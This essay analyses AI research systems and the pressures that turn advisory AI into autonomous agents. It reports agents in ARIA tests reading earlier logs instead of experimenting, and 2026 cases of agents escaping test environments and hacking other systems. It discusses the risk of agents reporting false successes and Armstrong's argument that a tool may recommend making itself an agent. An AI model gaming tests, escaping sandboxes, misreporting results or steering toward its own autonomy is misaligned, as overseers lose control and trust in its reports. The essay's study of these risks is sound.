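In the third case, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already discovered the answer but not yet published it, and they gave the system only a little background. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their main finding. This is the most impressive of the three results, because the system had to find an answer that people had reached through experiments. But the researchers knew that the question was a good one and that it had an answer,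 and a scientist using the system on an open problem wouldn't know either of those things.

Gottweis and colleagues point out that Co-Scientist relies on openly available papers and has access to few negative results. It could therefore recommend a compound that several laboratories have already tried and dropped without publishing the result. An agent with its own laboratory would find this out by repeating the failed experiment, while an adviser might hear of it sooner from a scientist who remembers it.

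### Robin and the size of an effect

Robin, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, also interprets the results of the experiments it suggests. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, proposed ten possible mechanisms and chose one to pursue. Certain cells at the back of the eye normally clear away debris, and Robin proposed finding drugs that help them do this better. It suggested a laboratory test for this and ranked 30 existing drugs.

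The researchers tested the top five, replacing one of the materials Robin had suggested with one they could get more easily. Robin analysed the data, recommended a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and proposed more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these. The most promising was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

Robin calculated that the drug ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analysed the same experiment calculated a 1.75-fold increase. Both concluded that the drug helped, but the difference would matter a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to pursue it. The human scientist also subtracted background signal, but there was very little of it, so this step doesn't obviously explain the gap. If the lower figure is right, a system that planned its next experiments from its own analysis would have greatly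 overestimated the drug's effect.

Robin's choices resembled those of experts. On average, 7.25 of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. It was also more consistent, making the same choice 88% of the time when a pair of drugs came up again, compared with 61% for the experts. This makes it a useful substitute for a panel of experts, though it would share any mistake they all make.

Robin originally chose which search or analysis to run next. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that it almost always followed the same order, so they replaced that part with a fixed program. At least for this kind of drug search, ordinary code could direct the work in place of an agent and call models for the individual steps. A less predictable project might be harder to reduce to a fixed sequence.

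### People as the hands

In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), people did all the laboratory work but made hardly any of the decisions. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve a routine procedure for joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them. In each of five rounds, the model proposed eight to ten variations on the joining step. Scientists tested each one, counted the successful bacterial colonies, and gave the best results back to the model.

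The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one from the same amount of DNA. The scientists answered the model's clarifying questions and postponed variations that needed materials they didn't have, but otherwise they ran what it proposed. Such a system is closer to an agent than an adviser, even though people do the lab work, because they mostly carry out its choices.

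Most of the gain didn't depend on feedback. The five rounds on the joining step brought a 2.6-fold improvement. For getting the DNA into the bacteria, GPT-5 suggested 13 variations at once, and the best brought a 36-fold improvement, which an adviser consulted only once would also have found. This doesn't show that feedback is unimportant in general, because the second step may have had more room for improvement.

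The feedback could also be misleading, because the scientists at first measured each variation only once. Many of the best eight did less well when the scientists tested them again, so a lucky result could influence the next round of suggestions. Repeating the promising tests before reporting the results would have helped, but replacing the scientists with a machine wouldn't have solved the problem. The study also had no group of human experts with the same number of attempts, so the 79-fold gain doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with people.

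OpenAI tested separately whether a robot could take over the manual work. Human scientists and a robot each ran the standard procedure and a version that GPT-5 had improved in the first round. The improved version did 2.39 times as well as the standard one when humans ran it and 2.13 times as well when the robot did. The robot's results were therefore good enough to show which procedure was better, but it was much worse than the humans at carrying out both, producing about a tenth as many colonies overall.

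The scientists already had the practical skills that the procedure required. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead studied 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly divided the participants into two groups and gave them eight weeks to work on a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, without human guidance. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

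Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group seemed to get somewhat further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

Besides lacking manual skill, the participants had to know what to ask, and some of the answers they got were wrong. Later models may give better help, but the trial suggests that an excellent plan is much less useful to people who can't carry it out. The kidney researchers can use advice that a beginner couldn't, and they are more likely to notice when it is wrong.

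### A closed loop with few turns

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected the same model, GPT-5, to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of making a protein in a mixture extracted from bacteria rather than in living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. This is a closed loop, since no person had to choose or approve the individual experiments.

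After six rounds in six months, the best mixture made a gram of protein for $422, 40% less than the $698 for the best published method. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. The six rounds covered 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000, the total for the whole project.

People still set the goal, wrote all the instructions that ran the robots, and prepared and loaded the materials. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and changed some solutions after it flagged disagreements between repeated measurements. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that people did by hand in small tubes.

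The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after the researchers had given GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the paper describing the best published method. They had also improved the DNA and the cell extract that went into every mixture. Because all this changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model's own experiments and how much from reading the paper or having better materials.

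GPT-5 made few serious errors. A checking program rejected designs that the robots couldn't perform, and of the 480 plates of mixtures that went ahead, only two had basic flaws. In one, a mistake in converting units meant that every mixture contained nothing but two kinds of sugar. A technician would probably have questioned that order, but the mistake wasted only one plate.

In some rounds, a second AI model graded the designs in the role of a senior scientist before the robots ran them. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high grades and others from designs with low grades. This is a small example of how hard it is to reward plans for how promising they look, although Smith and colleagues didn't set out to test the grading and drew no firm conclusion.

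Closing the loop by removing people between experiments saved little time here, because the results went back to the model only a few times in six months. If a researcher had taken a day to read and approve each round, the project would have lasted about six days longer. The robots saved far more time by preparing nearly 30,000 mixtures, in four copies each. A laboratory could keep the AI as an adviser and still get most of that benefit by using robots for work that people have approved.

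Such approval would have to be fairly general, because an average round contained almost 5,000 mixtures. A researcher could check the ingredients, the limits on their amounts and the reasons for the round, but not every mixture. The delay from waiting for approval would also matter much more where each test takes only minutes.

OpenAI acknowledges that the work involved one protein and one production system. The cheaper recipe that the loop found for that protein does not work equally well for all others. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, six were produced in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

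### An agent that writes papers

The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and its partners, does research on machine learning, where experiments are computer programs. It generates an idea, checks whether anyone has published something similar, writes and runs the code, and writes a paper about the results. It therefore does much more of the research than the systems that need a laboratory.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, tested the system by submitting three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They gave it the workshop's broad theme, the limitations of deep learning, and selected the most promising outputs at each stage, but didn't edit the papers. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

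One paper got an average score of 6.33, above the usual level for acceptance, and the other two fell below that level. The organisers would very probably have accepted the first, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned from the start.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If three ordinary papers each had that chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. One acceptance in three is therefore low by human standards, although no machine had achieved even one under these conditions before. Lu and colleagues also judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

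The AI Scientist's common faults included shallow ideas, code that didn't properly test them, and inaccurate references. The researchers who selected the papers had checked that the code ran and did what it was supposed to. They note that the system would have produced the same papers without their selection, along with many others. But someone would still have had to find the good ones.

The papers improved when the system could run more experiments for each one, according to an automated reviewer that agreed with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do. This supports the view that experimenting makes an AI better at research, but it doesn't show that the AI has to start the experiments itself, since a person could have run the same programs. The papers also got better with newer models. Since the system used models from 2025 or earlier, an agent built in December 2026 would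 probably do considerably better.

### Hidden rules in virtual worlds

None of these projects shows clearly whether a model has discovered something or combined things it had read. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, tried to separate the two. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds. Each has about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, so remembering a chemistry textbook doesn't help a model in a world where the chemistry is different.

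The Albert system divides the work between copies of one model. The first copy explores the world, and another proposes several hypotheses and experiments. A "Director" then chooses which experiment to run, and a "Technician" carries it out with simulated instruments. They continue until the Director judges that they have found all the rules, or until 24 hours have passed.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three rules in the ecology, physics or genetics world. This is good evidence that models can discover, by experiment, rules they could not have read about, although their success depends heavily on the subject.

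The scoring is lenient. Each score is the best of three attempts, and Albert loses no points for reporting rules that don't exist. A kidney researcher who received three true theories and two false ones, all stated with equal confidence, could waste a year on the false ones.

A second test is closer to a controlled comparison of how much freedom an AI should have. Rowstron and Chadha had four models search for the best mixture of 40 ingredients for a material, using noisy measurements and with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. They ran each model 50 times in each of four set-ups. In the simplest, the model could only use the instruments. In the others, it could also write its own programs, keep general advice from earlier attempts, or do both.

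The freedom to write programs brought little benefit by itself. Some models wrote small programs that helped them choose the next few tests, while others wrote huge searches that ran out of time. With this freedom, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

### What autonomy has cost

In early runs at ARIA, the agents could see the logs of previous attempts, and some tried to read them instead of working out the rules from new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha didn't regard this as cheating in a moral sense, since an old log is useful evidence to anyone trying to solve the problem. But it spoiled the test, so they had to isolate each run. An adviser without file access could have learned about the logs only if someone had shown them to it.

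Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed more serious cases during 2026, in which AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate the two companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

An AI can do this only if it can run programs on a computer that is connected to other machines. Research agents often have that access. GPT-5 got a computer and internet access halfway through the Ginkgo project, for good scientific reasons, and the project went better afterwards. An adviser that only sends text to a person has no such connection. But Co-Scientist needs the web for its literature searches, so even a system that does no experiments may have more ways to act than its users realise.

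A system of several AI agents might also reinforce its own errors. In Co-Scientist's tournament, copies of one model judge each other's hypotheses, and the system feeds patterns from those contests back to its other parts. If an impressive but invented argument won, the system might produce more like it, and the scientist would see only the winners. The same could happen in a team of agents that runs its own experiments.

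When an AI only advises, laboratory staff test its hypothesis with their own instruments, so an invented argument should fail at that point. An agent that also runs the test and analyses the data can report a success that never happened. People can reduce this risk without taking over the whole project, by keeping control of the final measurement or analysing the raw data themselves. Nothing suggests that Robin faked its ripasudil result, but the uncertainty of its figure became clear only after a person analysed the data again.

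### The missing comparison

The table shows who did what in each project.

| System | Chose the question | Designed the work | Carried it out | Read the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Scientists | The AI; experts chose which proposals to test | Laboratory staff | Scientists |
| Robin | Scientists, who named the disease | The AI; scientists chose which drugs to test | Laboratory staff | The AI and a scientist |
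| GPT-5 on copying DNA | Researchers | The AI | Laboratory staff | The AI, from the staff's counts |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Researchers | The AI, within fixed limits | Robots; staff prepared materials | The AI |
| The AI Scientist | The AI, within a set theme | The AI; researchers selected the best outputs | The AI | The AI |
| Albert | Researchers | The AI | The AI, in a simulation | The AI |

People set the question, or at least the theme, in every case. The mathematical results of 2026 are more impressive than anything in the table, but they needed no laboratory, so they provide little evidence about who should run one.

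No published study appears to have given the same model the same research task, once as an adviser and once as an agent. The two GPT-5 projects differed in who did the laboratory work, but also in task and scale. The first tried 57 variations and achieved a 79-fold gain over a standard procedure, while the second tried nearly 30,000 mixtures and achieved a 40% saving over the best published result. These results can't be compared because the tasks and baselines were different.

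OpenAI's robot test held the task constant, but it compared people and a robot carrying out a procedure that GPT-5 had already designed. ARIA held both the model and the task constant, but the AI ran its own experiments in every set-up. Neither study shows what happens when a person can refuse or change what the AI proposes.

An AI can contribute something new to laboratory science without running its own experiments. Co-Scientist and Robin both suggested treatments that then worked in cells or tissue. These results can't show whether agents using the same models would have found more, or found it sooner, or whether the experts who chose among the suggestions improved the results or threw away the best ideas. The systems' success rates are also uncertain, because research groups are more likely to publish their successes than their failures.

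A direct test would compare three conditions, each with the same problem, robots and number of experiments. In the first, a scaffold would send every proposal from a model straight to the robots. In the second, researchers would read each proposal from the same model and could change or refuse it. In the third, researchers would work without the AI, to show how much it contributed. Each condition would need several runs, because ARIA found large differences between attempts by the same model.

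An easy first test could use Albert. One copy of the model already proposes several experiments and the Director picks one, so a researcher could take the Director's place while everything else stayed the same. The virtual worlds have known rules, so both discoveries and false claims could be counted. The test should also record how often the researcher departs from the AI's first choice. If the researcher almost never does, the two conditions will differ little except in the time it takes to read the proposals.

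## Whether an advisory system would stay advisory

Suppose a test like this favours the adviser, and the kidney researchers decide to use one. They read every proposal and reject the ones they dislike. This arrangement might still not last, because an adviser differs very little from an agent and the researchers would have good reasons to stop reviewing its proposals.

### A few lines of code

A simple scaffold can turn an adviser into an agent, as Tallinn's "master" program showed. For an AI that produces new knowledge, the scaffold would send each answer to a robotic laboratory and add the result to the next question.

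Nobody has to retrain the model, and the model could write the program itself if someone asked it to.

The change could also happen gradually. In January, the researchers let the software repeat any test whose control sample failed. In March, they let it reorder chemicals that have run out. In June, they stop approving tests that cost less than $200, which make up nine in ten. Each step saves time at little risk, but people now decide only about the remaining tenth. Karnofsky's proposal allowed for this kind of relaxation.

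Readers raised the same problem in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's essay *Tools want to become agents*. One asked how anyone could stop people from making a tool more agent-like when each small addition seems like a good idea at the time. Another thought that automation normally progresses from answering questions to suggesting actions to carrying them out.

### When the best plan is to promote the planner

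Armstrong himself argues that the tool might recommend being turned into an agent. People ask it for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have, and those resources include the tool, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone on the staff. He concludes that for almost any goal the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and that this plan gets better as the tool gets cleverer.

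The "want" in his title needn't refer to a desire. Suppose the kidney researchers' tool scores plans by the probability of finding a drug within five years. A plan in which staff run the tests scores 0.20. The same plan with the tool connected directly to the robots scores 0.35, because it allows more rounds of testing in that time. Karnofsky's tool would display the second plan because it scores higher, just as Google Maps displays the faster road.

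A less explicit plan might have people copy the tool's software into another system, or arrange for them to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. Armstrong counted the second as an indirect way of making the tool an agent.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do something and then stop would stop, just as Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan could still turn the tool into an agent. His reply is correct, but it applies only to planners with open-ended options. Google Maps can't recommend turning itself into an agent because it searches only among routes, and neither can a program that searches only among molecules.

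Designers could tell such a planner to leave out any plan that gives it new powers. That would exclude plans that do so explicitly, but it is harder to write a rule against plans that do so indirectly. "Check with the adviser before buying equipment" is sensible advice, but a hundred similar instructions, each sensible on its own, could together leave people with nothing to decide.

The researchers could refuse, but if the tool's estimate is honest and accurate, refusing would lower their chance of finding a drug. They would be tempted to agree even if training had removed any hidden goals from the tool.

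### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern makes the economic case with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process saves at most the time that step took, so as some steps get faster, the slowest remaining step accounts for more of the total time.

Suppose one cycle of the kidney research takes 40 hours: 10 to design an experiment, 10 for people to review the design, and 20 to run it.

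| Arrangement | Design | Review | Experiment | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 10 h | 10 h | 20 h | 40 h | 1 |
| AI designs instantly | 0 h | 10 h | 20 h | 30 h | 1.33 |
| AI designs, shorter review | 0 h | 2 h | 20 h | 22 h | 1.82 |
| AI designs, no review | 0 h | 0 h | 20 h | 20 h | 2 |

After that, the experiment limits the speed, and even a far more intelligent AI can't go faster unless it finds a quicker experiment or needs fewer experiments. The third row shows that a two-hour review preserves most of the gain, which matters for anyone who wants to keep people involved. The researchers could also alternate between two projects, reviewing one while the robots work on the other. This would keep the laboratory in constant use, though each project would advance more slowly.

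Gwern points out that removing the human can be worthwhile even if the AI that replaces them is worse in other ways. Without review, some experiments will be badly designed and produce nothing useful. If this happens in a fraction *w* of cycles, each useful result takes 20/(1 − *w*) hours on average, which is less than the 30 hours needed with review as long as *w* is below one third. A laboratory that cared only about speed would therefore drop a ten-hour review even if one experiment in four was then wasted.

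How much a review slows research depends on how long the experiments take. If an experiment takes 2,000 hours, about a year of working time, the same ten-hour review adds only 0.5% to the cycle, and it saves as much time as it takes if it catches one bad design in 200. If the experiment is a one-hour simulation, removing the review makes the cycle 11 times as fast.

People therefore account for a large share of the time in software, machine-learning research, computer simulation and chemistry with tests that take minutes. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, if a human overseer caused half the delay, speeding up the rest of the system could at most double its overall speed. The human share is small in clinical trials, crop breeding and research on ageing. In mathematics, a proof checker can replace much of the human review without making the result less reliable.

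Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, accept that very capable AI could in theory work as an oracle without goals of its own. But human feedback is slow and expensive, and they expect that pressure to reduce it will push systems towards autonomy. They think the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous agents. They also emphasise the limit in the last row of the table, that faster thinking by an AI does not speed up chemical reactions or biological processes.

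### What happened to review at one company

Software is a good place to look for this pressure because programmers already work with AI in an advisory arrangement. An AI writes a change to the code, and a colleague is supposed to read the proposal, called a pull request, before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests with AI. By April 2026 their output had roughly doubled, and the company attributed about 90% of the pull requests to AI.

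Total proposals had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, partly because there were more developers. The number of people reviewing proposals had grown only 1.5-fold.

| Share of proposals with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Together, these figures imply that people looked at more than twice as many proposals as before, but the number that no person looked at grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three proposals a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through on an AI's approval alone.

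Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes weren't unusually common after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the old review had been unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and the gradual deterioration of code that nobody understands. The study also covered only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and had set a target for output but not for review. It therefore shows how quickly review can decline, but not how often it does.

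Scientific publishing may be going the same way. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it. AI reviewers are useful, but they can't simply replace human ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with the help of 45 scientists. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the human panel's specific criticisms. AI reviewers also repeated each other far more than people did, so a laboratory that replaced three human reviewers with three AIs would get fewer independent opinions than the number of reviewers suggests.

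### How far agents can go alone

People have less reason to remove a reviewer if the AI often fails without one. The evaluation group METR measures this with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially at tasks that a computer can check.

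At the original pace, a horizon of one hour would grow to eight hours within a year. But a 50% success rate is far too low for a laboratory to stop checking. The exact horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time barely depends on the method of analysis, but that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the measured horizon were ten hours, the length of the design step in the kidney example, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

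Real work is harder than these tests. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

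The gap seems to be largest where the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Even so, METR rated newer models as borderline above the bar on this task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Choosing a direction for research is a similar task, and OpenAI still leaves it to people. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined projects of up to a few days, while people set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to release. The company aims to have an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

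For now, people remain in charge partly because they are needed. That reason weakens as the models improve, and it may disappear first for the routine decisions that make up most of a reviewer's day.

### Approving out of habit

Reviewers can also stop exercising control while keeping their jobs. After a hundred good proposals, a researcher reasonably expects the next one to be good and reads it less carefully.

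*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested what happens when a reviewer trusts a drafter too much. The reviewers were AI models, so the result concerns the logic of checking rather than human boredom. Errors occurred in 30% of the drafts, and reviewers who knew this always looked something up. When reviewers were told the rate was 3%, 29 out of 40 looked up nothing, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Averaged over all 40 reviews, the misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of work later. Every reviewer who looked at a line that exposed the error corrected it, so the missed errors came from a lack of suspicion rather than a lack of ability.

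The paper also gives a rule for deciding when review can safely stop. If people will accept an error rate of *q*, they should first see about 3/*q* audited cases in a row without an error. For a rate of 1%, that is 300 cases, since a system with that error rate would pass 300 audits only about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

At ten proposals a week, the kidney researchers would need 30 weeks. By then they might well have switched to a newer model, and the old model's record would be weaker evidence about the new model.

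People also lose skills they don't use. Gwern compares overseers to drivers who follow satellite navigation and no longer know the way. This can end with people having a much smaller role, as happened in "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human partners mainly picked among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people then limited themselves to preparing openings.

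A team of a person and a chess program loses nothing important by leaving the moves to the program, because the shared goal is to win and the rules define winning. An AI research adviser, however, might be better than its users at choosing experiments and still be wrong about what they value or which risks they would accept. If they can no longer follow its reasoning, they can't correct it on those points either.

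*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput and treat oversight as a separate matter. The overseer then faces more material than anyone can follow. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends ongoing investment in training overseers. The kidney researchers could design every tenth experiment without the adviser, then compare their design with the adviser's. They could also plant errors in some proposals to see whether reviewers notice, though planted errors may be easier to find than the adviser's own. Both measures take up time the laboratory was trying to save.

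### What keeps people in charge

Law can resist this pressure for a long time. Regulators still require airlines to fly with two pilots, although the autopilot handles most of a normal flight. A drug trial needs an ethics committee's approval and a doctor responsible for the patients, even if an AI wrote the plan. A competitor can't gain an advantage by leaving these people out, because it couldn't legally sell its product.

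Liability gives a hospital a financial reason to keep a reviewer, even when the review is slow, if the hospital has to pay for harm the reviewer would have prevented. Insurers may insist on one. Licensing gives individuals a reason to review carefully, because a doctor who signs whatever the software proposes can lose the right to practise. Customers can also keep people involved, since many patients would refuse a treatment that no doctor had considered.

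Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Genewein and colleagues think a large, visible accident could make people much less tolerant of autonomous AI. They cite evidence that the public already supports regulation even if it delays benefits.

However, a law that requires a signature doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks before signing. The silent approvals at the software company would satisfy many such rules. Gwern doubts that pilots make flying safer on balance, given how many accidents now involve human error. A useful rule would have to ensure that reviewers have enough time, see the underlying data and can refuse without being punished for the delay.

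These protections also vary by field. They are strongest in medicine, where experiments are slow and review adds relatively little delay, and weakest in software and AI research, where review takes up much of each research cycle and nobody needs a licence to run an experiment. An advisory system for kidney disease might therefore stay advisory for decades, while one that helps design the next AI model might become an agent within a year.

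### Proposals to favour tools

Some researchers want governments to address this through regulation. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, argued in a 2024 essay that countries should build tool AI instead of racing to build general systems they can't control. He proposed binding national safety standards, like those for medicines, that would require a company to show it could control a system before selling it. Controllable tools could meet these standards, but companies couldn't sell autonomous general AI until someone knew how to make it safe.

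Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the same institute, set out a more detailed scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. Systems that lacked at least one of the three properties would face lighter rules, which would give companies a financial reason to leave out autonomy. He also proposed legal limits on computing power, including a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a model.

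The first difficulty is enforcement. A cap on training limits how capable a model can be, but the same model can be an adviser in one laboratory and an agent in another, and the difference may be whether a person or a line of code approves each proposal. A company that runs the model on its own computers might notice questions arriving every few seconds all night, suggesting that code is sending them, but nobody can monitor a downloaded model this way. A fixed cap also restricts capability less over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for four years, the same cap would allow performance that had previously required 81 times as much computing.

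Rules could apply to actions instead. A chemical supplier, a DNA manufacturer or a hospital can require a named person to approve each order, whatever software prepared it. Such approvals are easier to check than the inside of a laboratory's computer system, and they would cover the kidney project well. They would do little about agents that write software or run experiments on other AIs, because that work doesn't involve such orders.

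The second difficulty is competition. If one country requires human review and another doesn't, companies may move to the second, and the stricter country may fall behind in industries where review takes up much of the time. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that military and economic rivalry tends to favour states that adopt powerful technology, whether or not it is good for people. They doubt that governments will agree on common rules.

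Tegmark answers that no government gains by winning a race to build something it can't control, so each has a selfish reason to restrict its own companies. This argument is persuasive for an AI that might escape all control, if governments believe in the danger. It is much less persuasive for the agents that companies already sell, which mostly do what their owners want and bring in money now. A laboratory that removes its reviewer speeds up immediately, while much of the added risk falls on other people.
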